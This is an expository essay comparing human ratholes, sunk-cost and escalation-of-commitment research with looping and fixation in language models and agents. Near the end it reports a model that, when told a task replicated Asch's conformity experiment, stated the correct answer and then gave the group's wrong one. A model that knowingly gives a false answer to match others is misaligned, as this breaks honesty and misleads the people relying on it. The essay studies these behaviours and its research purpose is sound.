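# Persistence with failing approaches in people and in language models

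## What counts as persisting with a failing approach?

People who work on hard problems sometimes stay with an approach long after they stop making progress. Engineers call this going down a rathole. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also get stuck repeating a sentence, returning to a step that already failed, or retrying a command that just produced an error. From the outside, the human and model behaviors can look much alike.

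The programmer in the first case is D3, one of three developers whose recorded live streams Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) watched for *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*. D3 was adding a confirmation dialog to an open-source program, but the dialog's cancel and confirm options did not work. After looking at an example online, he decided the problem was asynchronous calls, which let a program continue without waiting for a result. He rewrote the code accordingly, but the bug remained. He kept changing one function's return value and adding log statements, and after half an hour he gave up. He fixed the bug the next day, and his commit history suggests the cause was a missing call unrelated to anything he had been reading about.

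The second case comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), who gave a small model a competition problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. Then it worked out that each word is its pair of letters in alphabetical order, which the problem had already stated. It worked this out again, moved on briefly, and came back to it. Eventually it produced little except variants of "the word is the pair sorted", and it never escaped the loop.

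A rathole is a line of work that a person keeps pursuing after it has stopped being worth pursuing. Starting from a wrong idea is not enough to make the work a rathole, since a lot of ordinary debugging starts that way. In a controlled experiment with 20 developers, Alaboudi and LaToza found that only 39% of the explanations that developers wrote down for a bug were correct.

Persisting with a failing approach seems to be common. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues observed ten developers at a startup for up to an hour each and coded 2,084 actions. They labelled an action "fixation" when the developer held to an initial assumption without adjusting it enough to new or contradictory evidence. They gave 477 actions this label, and the developers later had to undo, redo or discard 428 of them. The coders worked from transcripts, so hindsight may have made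 them more likely to see fixation where things turned out badly.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Once a paragraph about sorted pairs is in the context, every later token depends partly on that paragraph. Training sets the model's internal parameters beforehand, and they normally stay fixed during a run, so only the text carries over from one step to the next.

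How the software picks the token matters a good deal. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. If the model gives token *i* a score *z_i*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. The probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why people treat greedy decoding as temperature zero. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when its lead is small, so it repeats a choice if the same situation recurs and the same token is still the most likely.

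An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, receives the results and then chooses its next action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists what a typical agent has to go on: the task instructions, the history of its actions and their results, and its current observation of the environment. It treats redoing completed steps or ignoring earlier outcomes as a separate kind of error. An agent may click the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, but an agent that redoes a finished step usually has evidence in its context that the step is done.

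### Four forms of model persistence

A *text loop* is output that repeats the same words again and again. It is the easiest form to count, but the threshold still needs care. Pipis and colleagues flag a response when some 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appears at least 20 times. When they tried a 10-gram appearing 10 times, the count rose sharply, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

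In a *reasoning loop*, the chain of thought keeps returning to the same step or idea, whether or not the wording repeats. The letter-sorting model began this way and ended in a text loop. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems, has a category for replies that repeat the same planning and fail to resume earlier progress. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder measure. It reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that tested two openly released models on hacking puzzles and flagged "stagnant reasoning" when the text of consecutive reasoning steps overlapped by more than 75%. This happened in 55.3% of one model's runs and 3.6% of the other's, a gap so large that a general rate for "language models" would make little sense without naming the models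 tested.

An *action loop* is an agent repeating an action, or cycling among a few, without progress. Researchers have not settled on one way to detect it:

- Seah and colleagues count the same tool call with exactly the same arguments three or more turns in a row. An agent that alternates between two useless commands escapes this count.
- *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. This catches cycles, but applied to office work it would also catch an agent that fills in the same three fields for two different customers.
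- *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares two consecutive stretches of steps and asks whether the second repeats the first in meaning with no observable progress. This is closest to the definition above. The price is that somebody, possibly another language model, has to judge what counts as progress.

The last form is *keeping to a wrong plan while the wording and actions vary*. A program that searches for repetition will miss it. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent that picks its actions step by step with one that writes a full plan in advance. About 21% of the first agent's actions were repeats, against 19% of the planner's, and the paper traces many of the planner's failures to plans that had drifted from the right sequence. The two-point gap is weak evidence, particularly since both agents' software halted a run when an action recurred more than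 three times on the same observation. The distinction is still real. Seah and colleagues also had a model scan transcripts for "approach fixation" separately from repeated actions, and it flagged both much more often on hard tasks.

Human ratholes mostly take this last form. D3, for example, kept trying new edits in a part of the program that did not contain the bug. So the kind of model persistence that most resembles a rathole on the surface is also the hardest to count. Researchers can more easily count other kinds, but those have no obvious counterpart in healthy adults at work.

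### When persistence is a mistake

Sticking with something difficult is often right, so the comparison needs a standard for when it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that continuing will succeed, *V* the value of success and *c* the value of the further time, effort and other resources that continuing would use. Continuing is worth *p × V − c*, and it is right only if this is more than the value of the best alternative, which may be another approach or stopping.

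Suppose completing a task is worth $100. Continuing with the present approach has a 0.2 chance of success and will cost another $30, so its expected value is 0.2 × $100 − $30 = −$10. A new approach has a 0.5 chance of success and will cost $40, so its expected value is 0.5 × $100 − $40 = $10. The worker should switch, even after spending $200 on the present approach, because that money is gone either way and the new approach is still better by $20.

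The better alternative to continuing may be to stop rather than to switch methods. If the new approach's chance of success is only 0.25, its value falls to −15, below the −10 for continuing. Stopping is worth 0, so it is better than either.

The past still matters under this rule. Earlier work can lower *c*, because a nearly finished job needs little more, and earlier failures should lower *p*. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an approach is sound and each attempt works half the time, and a 40% chance that it is unsound and never works. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After three failures, the probability that the approach is sound is (0.6 × 0.125) / (0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4), or about 0.16, and the next attempt has roughly an 8% chance of success. An agent may be right to keep resending a request to an overloaded server for a while, but if the command contains a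 spelling mistake, *p* is zero from the first attempt.

The rule also judges a choice by what the person had reason to expect, which hindsight can obscure. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) describes a kernel developer who spent 2 hours and 25 minutes on a deadlock, a fault in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, that the latest patch had already fixed. The developer spent 52 of those minutes finding which change introduced the bug and 12 looking for earlier fixes, both sensible ways to avoid studying more than a million lines of unfamiliar code. Across the 17 tasks in the study, developers spent on average 57% of their time working out what was wrong and 13% on the repair. An hour without results is fairly normal in debugging and is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

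For an agent, *c* is the computing time and money its user spends. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit on their agents' runs, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes, so for those models and tasks *p* was close to zero by the time a run reached the old limit. Quitting can also break the rule. Under the standard prompt, one of the two models abandoned about 40% of the runs it failed and the other fewer than 10%, but we can't judge either figure without knowing how many of those tasks the model could still have completed.

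### Three faults behind the same behaviour

A person or an agent can fall foul of this rule in at least three ways.

One form is *not noticing the failure*. A developer in the study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspected that a query was returning nothing because of his syntax, so he tried five variations. His programming environment had stopped working, so he could learn nothing from any of them. When he noticed that the editor no longer coloured his code, he restarted the environment and had to try all five again. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) similarly describes web agents that lose track of which step they are on and start repeating an action.

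Another form is *noticing the failure but misjudging whether to continue*. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw developers reject warnings and errors that contradicted their beliefs and continue anyway. These developers gave the evidence too little weight, so their *p* stayed too high. The sunk cost effect also belongs here, although it involves giving weight to what one has already spent and cannot recover, which should not be in the calculation at all.

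The third is *deciding to switch but not managing it*. In one of the transcripts from Seah and colleagues, an agent wrote that it was giving up, then repeated this word for word on the next turn. It had apparently decided to quit but could not do so. The fault may have been in the software around the model, because the agent said it was quitting because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and the command for giving up was itself a tool call. A clearer case occurs when people want to try something else but have nothing else to try. Another of the live-streaming programmers spent about 20 minutes testing suggestions from the web, and got past the problem only when two viewers told him to look at how his program linked to a library.

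These faults are hard to tell apart from the outside, even with an experiment. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 200 points at which a monitor had judged an agent to be failing, through repetition, stalling or poorly grounded reasoning, and continued each one twice from the same state. Agents recovered in 33.5% of cases when left alone and in 60.5% when given a diagnosis of the problem and guidance on what to do. The improvement fits a failure to notice and a lack of alternatives equally well, because the agents received the diagnosis and the guidance in the same message.

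### Observations that could tell causes apart

Similar behaviour can have different causes. A manager who keeps funding a doomed product and a model that keeps restating a fact both persist, but the manager may be protecting a reputation, while the model can repeat itself without having one to protect. Researchers can distinguish between possible causes by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and observing how the persistence responds. Five changes are especially useful.

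- Responsibility. Does whoever chose the failing course stick to it more than someone who inherited it? If so, a need to justify the choice becomes a plausible cause.
- The amount invested. With future prospects held equal, does a larger past outlay bring more persistence? Testing this in a model calls for care, because a longer history of work usually also means a longer and more repetitive context. The experimenter has to change the stated sum and leave the length of the text alone.
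- Whose work it was. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found developers giving undue weight to things they had made themselves. The equivalent test for a model is to show it the same failed attempt either as its own earlier output or as somebody else's. This differs from responsibility, since a person can choose a plan that others carry out.
- A fresh start. If clearing the context and setting the task again ends the problem, something in the earlier text was sustaining it. If the same error returns, the cause more likely lies in what the model learned in training, or in the task itself. With people the test is muddier: D3 fixed his bug a day later, but he had also gone to other developers for help.
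- Added randomness. If a slightly higher temperature breaks a loop, the repeated choice was probably winning by a small margin. A mistaken plan may survive the change and merely come out in different words. *Probing an Embodied LLM* reports fewer action loops when the model's perception was noisier, though that is an association. More variety is not the same as more success, either. In the tests by Seah and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 gave one model about 142% more distinct tool calls while its average score fell by 39%. (Their closing summary attributes the decline to the other model, so the direction is safer to rely on than the figure.)

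## Why do people keep investing in a failing course?

Psychologists have often tested two of these changes on people, varying who made the original choice and how much has already been invested in it. They mostly study the first under the name *escalation of commitment*, which means investing more in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, and the second under the name *sunk cost effect*. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. For example, someone who sits through a play because the ticket was expensive isn't responding to bad news, and a manager who keeps funding a failing product to save face may not care how much it has cost so far.

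### Two divisions and $20 million

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had 240 business students play the financial executive of a company with falling profits. The story began in 1967, when the company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. In the second part, set in 1972, the students saw how both divisions had done since and divided another $20 million between the two as they liked.

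Half the students made the 1967 choice themselves, and the other half learned that a predecessor had made it. Within each half, some students read that the funded division had done well while the other declined, and the rest read the reverse. Students who made the first choice also wrote their names on each page of the case to strengthen their sense of responsibility, according to Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, who later gave the task to a language model. These were the average sums that the previously funded division received in 1972:

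| Who made the 1967 choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Only students who had picked the losing division themselves gave it more than $10 million, which was half the money. Any greater need for research money in a struggling division doesn't explain this by itself, because students who inherited the losing division could see the same need and gave it about $3.6 million less.

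Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people who have made a bad choice invest more in the hope of proving it right. The experiment didn't test whether people persist more when they have already spent more, because the first investment was $10 million in every condition.

### Theatre tickets and a doomed aeroplane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The seller described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the colour-coded ticket stubs of the other 54.

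Over the first five plays, buyers who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. All the buyers had the same plays to see and had already paid, so the price should not have affected how many tickets they used. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18 tickets, respectively).

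This is weak evidence for such a famous result. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the first-half differences passed the usual 5% threshold only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of nearly 8%. A $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent.

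Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. In one, the reader is president of an airline company that has put $10 million into a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. Other students read about the same rival, but in their version the project hadn't been started, and an employee suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on it. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

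Arkes and Blumer also asked the question in the third person, about "Acme Airlines", so the reader was no longer the president. Support for finishing the plane fell to 37 of 58 people, while only 2 of 37 supported starting it. Responsibility seems to add to the effect here, but most of the effect remains without it.

It is hard to tell whether sunk costs explain students' answers to a question about ski trips. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, found that both were on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when other students imagined winning their choice of the two trips from a radio station, 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip, though they had paid nothing. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question said about enjoyment, and the students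 who imagined paying may have done the same.

### What the rival explanations predict

If self-justification is the cause, people should persist mainly with failing choices they made themselves. Staw's results fit this prediction, but *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers another explanation. People who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit one include some who would have chosen differently. In two experiments, participants who weren't responsible for the choice but preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as those who were responsible. Once preference was accounted for, responsibility had no further effect. So a manager who keeps funding a failing product may still believe in it, rather than be trying to justify the original decision.

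In the earlier rule, such a manager's *p* is too high. Arkes and Blumer found a little of this optimism in the aeroplane story. Students who had money in the project gave it a 41% chance of financial success, and those who didn't gave it 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the spending or the other way round. Later work by Arkes and Hutzel (2000) suggests that the optimism follows from the decision to invest.

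A second explanation, often called loss aversion, comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. What matters here is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer set out a version by the economist Richard Thaler, about going to a football game in a blizzard. Suppose that losing *x* dollars feels like −2√x, that the blizzard is as bad as losing $16, and that the game is worth +8. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because going is worth 8 − 2√16 = 0 and so is staying at home. Someone who paid $9 feels that loss either way:

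stay at home: −2√9 = −6

go to the game: 8 − 2√(16 + 9) = −2

The second person goes because the blizzard, though just as bad, hurts less on top of an existing loss. This account predicts that people will persist more after larger losses, whoever made the original choice, and will stop once they have accepted the loss and judge further gains and losses from there. It also predicts that people who are behind will favor long shots, and Arkes and Blumer cite a finding that long shots at a racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day.

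Arkes and Blumer thought people persist because they don't want to be wasteful. They asked students to imagine buying a TV dinner for $3, then an identical one for $5 for a friend, who cancels after both are cooked, so one dinner must be thrown away. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Neither choice saves money, since the $8 is already spent and the dinners are identical, so a dislike of waste seems a good explanation. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later repeated three other scenarios by Arkes and reproduced the results of two. In one of these, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

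In 1999 Arkes and Ayton extended this idea, arguing that adults learn "don't waste" as a sensible rule and then apply it where there is nothing left to save, so animals and young children should be less prone to the error. Gwern Branwen reviews the evidence on both in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. In an experiment with mice, mothers defended litters of eight pups against an intruder more fiercely than litters of four. Mothers with four pups fought equally hard whether they had been raising four or eight until that day, so they were responding to future prospects rather than past effort. The evidence on children fits less well. In one study that Branwen cites, the share of answers that correctly ignored sunk costs rose from 16% in the youngest group to 37% among adults, the opposite of what Arkes and Ayton would expect.

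People may instead persist because they have nearly finished, however much they have spent. The radar-evading plane scenario can't separate these two explanations, because the version in which money has been spent is also the one in which the plane is 90% complete. Conlon and Garland (1993) and Boehne and Paese (2000), among others, varied the two independently and found robust effects of completion but none of money spent. This is a serious problem for interpreting many questionnaire results as sunk cost effects. Finishing a nearly complete job is often sensible, but less so if the finished plane will lose out to a better one.

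The last explanation is social. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, argues from three preregistered studies that people persist to protect their reputations and relationships. They did so especially when other people had invested, or when staying committed showed they were reliable. This persistence faded when they had no audience and no obligation. Mattei calls the studies "waste-free", presumably because they were designed so that a wish to avoid waste couldn't explain the results.

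The social account holds only if audiences reward persistence, and they seem to. Mattei found that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated people who escalated after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. So a manager may gain personally from continuing a project that the company should drop. This explanation works less well for the theatre-goers, who had no obvious audience for how many of their tickets they used.

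### How strong is the effect?

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have mostly disappointed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which people had chosen the losing division themselves, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave all four conditions to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had. Responsibility made no difference, alone or in combination with bad results. Participants simply gave more to the division that was doing well. (The paper calls this last result consistent with Staw, but Staw's averages run the other way.)

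Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish version because it might also improve memory. If self-justification drives the effect, leaving it out could have weakened the effect. The most recent replication attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), was preregistered and reports partial support for Staw.

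*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that the more money or time people have already spent, the more they escalate their commitment to a failing course. But pooling studies can't remove a flaw that many of them share, such as failing to separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being close to completion. The meta-analysis may also miss unpublished null results.

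Larger experiments with real choices find a much smaller sunk cost effect. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, a working paper from the research centre CAGE, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) randomised what 1,806 people paid to enter an online task. Varying the price by $2 for a 14-minute task changed the time people spent on it by 1.1 minutes, or 0.09 standard deviations. They also ran a field experiment on 11,328 YouTube videos, letting viewers skip the opening advertisement at once, after 5 seconds or after 10. A sunk cost effect should make people who have waited longer watch more of the video. The wait had no significant overall effect on engagement, partly because the share of viewers who left before the video began was 5.2 percentage points higher with the 10-second wait than with no wait.

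The theatre study's use of discounts may also be part of the problem. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use a model of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point to argue that handing out discounts may not produce the sunk-cost effect at all. A buyer who expected to pay $15 and paid $8 has sunk less money, but may also feel they have gained something.

People might be more reluctant to abandon a failing course after investing effort than after investing money, and debugging is mostly effort. Early evidence for this was poor. Cunha and Caldieraro reported in 2009 that people stuck with a slightly inferior product if choosing it had taken more mental work, but Otto repeated the experiment several times in 2010 and did not find the effect. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, suspected that the type of decision explained the poor evidence.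 Someone choosing between two products ends up with a product either way, whereas someone who drops a half-finished project gets nothing for the work.

Researchers offered people small projects, each with a stated chance of success and an arithmetic problem to solve. Some projects ended after one problem. Others turned out to need a second, and participants could then continue or give up. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant among 36 people in the laboratory would take on an average project about 75% of the time before doing any work on it, and continue with it about 93% of the time after solving an easy first problem. Among 89 people online, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

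These differences are large, but some of the increase could be rational. Participants knew at the first decision that a second problem might follow, so going ahead could mean two problems. By the second decision only one was left, so *c* had fallen. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that participants had by then spent more time on the project, so the effects of time and effort are hard to separate.

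A cleaner comparison is between second decisions that followed a hard problem and those that followed an easy one. Starting with a hard problem made no overall difference. In both experiments, though, people who had started with a hard problem were more willing to continue when the next one was also hard. A sunk cost effect could produce this pattern, but so could practice or selection, since everyone who reached the second decision after a hard problem had already agreed to do one.

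The clearest evidence that the sunk cost effect exists comes from an experiment that involved no unfinished project. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a better one. The new lottery was dominant, meaning that anyone who cared only about the prizes had no reason to refuse it, yet 23% kept the one they had earned. Ronayne and colleagues attribute roughly a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. The sunk cost effect is probably real, but more than three quarters of people in this test did not show it.

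### Can it be reasonable to honour sunk costs?

Branwen argues that much of what people call the sunk cost fallacy is not a mistake, and that there is little evidence that it does individuals real harm. Past spending can provide information about the chance of success. If one of ten boxes holds a prize, the first box has a 1 in 10 chance of holding it, but after six empty boxes the next has a 1 in 4 chance. A person who has already paid to open six therefore has more reason to open another than someone just starting. Failures raise the chance of success here because the prize is guaranteed to be in one of the boxes, whereas in the previous section's example they lowered it because the whole approach might have been unsound. Real projects usually combine the two situations.

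Branwen also points to switching costs and the value of finishing things. A person who always moves to the most promising project, and is over-optimistic about new ones, may never finish anything or learn what a finished project is worth. Governments can also persist because a choice that wastes public money can still suit the politicians who make it. The British government privately thought the supersonic airliner Concorde a commercial disaster, but political and legal problems kept both Britain and France from pulling out.

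These are good reasons to be slow to accuse people of a fallacy, but most of them don't justify honouring sunk costs for their own sake. Information changes *p* and switching costs change the value of the alternative, so the rule about future costs and benefits already counts both. A politician who continues for the sake of a career is also weighing future benefits, though different ones. If none of these reasons applies, the money already spent is no reason to continue.

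IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) offers a more direct defence, presenting work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie. They argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to rank two careers, yet not think them exactly equal. Once they have picked one, that choice gives them a reason to continue, because a person who reopens the question every year may never make much progress in either.

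This seems right, but it covers only choices in which neither option is clearly better, so it can't justify keeping the worse lottery. The article's examples are less persuasive. They include John le Carré, whose first two books sold modestly before the third became a bestseller, and Apple's failed Lisa computer, whose graphical interface went into the Macintosh. In both cases persistence led to success, and the article leaves out writers whose first two books sold modestly and whose later books did too. The article does concede that the real challenge for a leader is to tell a Concorde from a Lisa, and having spent a lot on a project doesn't help a leader do that.

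### What gets people to stop

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen the losing division themselves gave it $13.1 million, while those who took over from a predecessor gave it $9.4 million. This suggests that handing the decision to somebody new can reduce further investment. If it does, the cause must be something the newcomer lacks, such as a choice to justify, a reputation at stake or a liking for the project. Waste and nearness to completion would then be less likely as the main causes, because the newcomer faces both.

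Handing responsibility to someone new does not reliably help, however. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this remedy again in 2022, with mixed results. In *Vicarious entrapment* (2009), Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found that newcomers who felt a psychological connection to the original decision-maker tended to escalate too. The work on preferences by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that the newcomer should be someone who would have chosen differently in the first place, since a loyal deputy who always liked the project may do no better.

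*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce commitment to a losing course without replacing the decision-maker. People committed less if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change policy if they missed it. Making a bad outcome less threatening to them also helped, as did holding them accountable for how they decided instead of for the result. Schulz-Hardt and others repeated the accountability part in 2021 and did not get the original effects with materials as close as possible to the originals. They then tried a stronger version, but the replication still counts as a failure.

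Even when setting a limit in advance works, it is weak evidence of why people keep investing. People set the limit before they have a loss to feel or a mistake to defend, so it should help against both loss aversion and self-justification. It should even help someone who has not noticed that the project is failing, as long as somebody checks the target. Making failure less threatening is a better test of the cause. This makes failure easier to admit without changing the project's finances, so if people then invest less, they were probably protecting themselves.

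Teaching people to ignore sunk costs seems to help very little. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs, and 20 chose the $100 trip. So did 22 of 61 psychology students who had studied no economics and 19 of 59 who had studied some. This may suggest that ignorance of the rule is not the problem, although the ski trip is a doubtful test for the reason already given.

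Mattei's results suggest that it would help if people could drop a project without looking unreliable to those who backed it. That may be difficult in an organisation, because people also respond to the remedy. Branwen describes a bank that took measures to stop its loan officers from escalating and found that some of them evaded them, though lending decisions seem to have improved overall. Officers who had only misunderstood sunk costs would have had little reason to evade the measures.

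## Does past investment hold language models as it holds people?

Researchers have given language models similar tests, and the results depend a good deal on the form of the test. Models usually recommend dropping a failing project when they read a short story about one, but when they have to work through a task step by step, they sometimes stick with a poor option longer than people do.

### Staw's task with a model in charge

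Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's two-division task to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and ran it 2,000 times. In half the runs, the model chose which division got the first $10 million. Its instructions then said that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it took over from a predecessor. These were the average sums, out of $20 million, that it then gave to the previously funded division:

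| Who made the 1967 choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave its own earlier choice about half a million dollars less than it gave a predecessor's, whereas Staw's students gave their own losing choice nearly $4 million more. But the model's allocation depended far more on results, which moved it by $9 million or more, than on who had made the earlier choice. The model mainly backed whichever division was doing well, which is how participants in the Polish replication of Staw's experiment behaved, though not Staw's own students.

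Responsibility may not explain even the small gap. The warning about the model's job appeared only in runs where the model made the first choice, and such a warning might make a model stricter with a losing division. The funded divisions also differed, because the model chose based on their records, while the predecessor's division was picked at random.

In another 2,000 runs, the model advised a vice-president who proposed either reinvesting in the same division or moving the money to the other one. After bad results, it never endorsed reinvesting, which seems sensible, but it endorsed moving the money only 12.6% of the time. After good results, it endorsed reinvesting in 5.6% of runs and moving the money away from the successful division in 85.8%. Barkett and colleagues describe the model as following a cost-benefit logic, but that is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% figure, or with the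 $14 million the same model gave to successful divisions when it made the decision itself. A fault in the prompts or scoring seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Two agents in discussion, and one with a biography

The model did escalate when Barkett and colleagues had two agents discuss the decision. After their first choice turned out badly, the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing $20 million. Equal partners escalated in 249 of 251 discussions (99.2%), and pairs in which one agent decided and the other only advised escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). In 500 runs alone in the same position, the model never gave the losing division more than $8 million.

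Equal partners may talk each other into agreement, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Barkett and colleagues did not test a single model thinking for three rounds, so the length of the discussion may matter more than having a partner. Their figures also need checking. They report that one division received an average share of 0.462 under the hierarchy, 0.992 among peers and 0.487 overall, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 0.73.

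In the last study, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one research division for more than two decades, but that division was now declining while another gained ground. The executive held stock options that depended on the declining division, was going through a divorce, was paying a child's college fees, and risked losing both job and reputation. In the prompt, the decision would also shape the executive's legacy, and the model had to weigh the trade-offs as a leader facing sunk costs and reputation management. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

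This study had no control group. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, but nobody knows whether the model would have split the money evenly without the biography. They could have run the same two divisions without the biography or, better, kept the biography and moved the stock options to the rising division. The 2,000 runs also contain less information than 2,000 varied answers would, because the published quartiles imply that at least a quarter gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%.

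Obedience to a role explains the result at least as well as a bias does. The prompt told the model to play someone with strong personal reasons to support the division, and such a person may gain from funding it even if the company loses, much like the politicians who kept Concorde going. A model can play that person convincingly without having the bias itself. The result still matters to companies that give their agents roles, because a prompt such as "you are the founder of this product" could introduce some of the same motives.

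### A story that gives away the answer

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. Bose gave the model stories about struggling projects and asked whether to continue them. The test varied whether a story included a sentence about earlier investment, but not the amount invested.

Bose ran this comparison in 12 versions, with 160 answers in each. The investment sentence made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 percentage points in the other three. Bose's benchmark for people, taken from earlier research, is a change of about 35 points.

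However, Bose's stories made the right answer very easy to find, because they described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. Arkes and Blumer told their students that a rival had a better plane, but left them to work out what that implied. A model that accepts the descriptions in Bose's stories will drop the project whether or not they mention past spending. A harder test would make continuing and stopping almost equally attractive, so that even a slight influence from past spending could change the answer.

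Other story-based tests give weak support to the same conclusion. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that biasing details shifted the judgements of three older models by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. These figures combine sunk costs with anchoring (being drawn towards a number one has just seen) and two other biases, so they don't isolate the effect of sunk costs.

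### Models have read about the experiments

Staw's subjects didn't know what he was testing, but language models learn from text that describes these experiments, their expected results, and the advice to ignore sunk costs. This could distort a test in either direction, because a model might imitate the people in the original study or follow the advice. In either case, we wouldn't learn much about how the model behaves when a task doesn't remind it of these experiments.

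Bose tried to measure how much a model's responses reflect what it has read about such experiments. Half the prompts told the model which psychological effect was being studied, and half presented the same task as routine work. Half used the textbook scenario, and half used an invented one with the same structure. The model may be acting out what it has read if the effect appears only when the prompt names it, and may be recalling one particular study if the effect disappears with the invented scenario.

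The method proved useful on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch, the model conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials, or 39.2% with an invented task about strings of symbols. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable personality. With the invented task, the rate fell to 3.8%, which suggests that the model had been recalling the original experiment.

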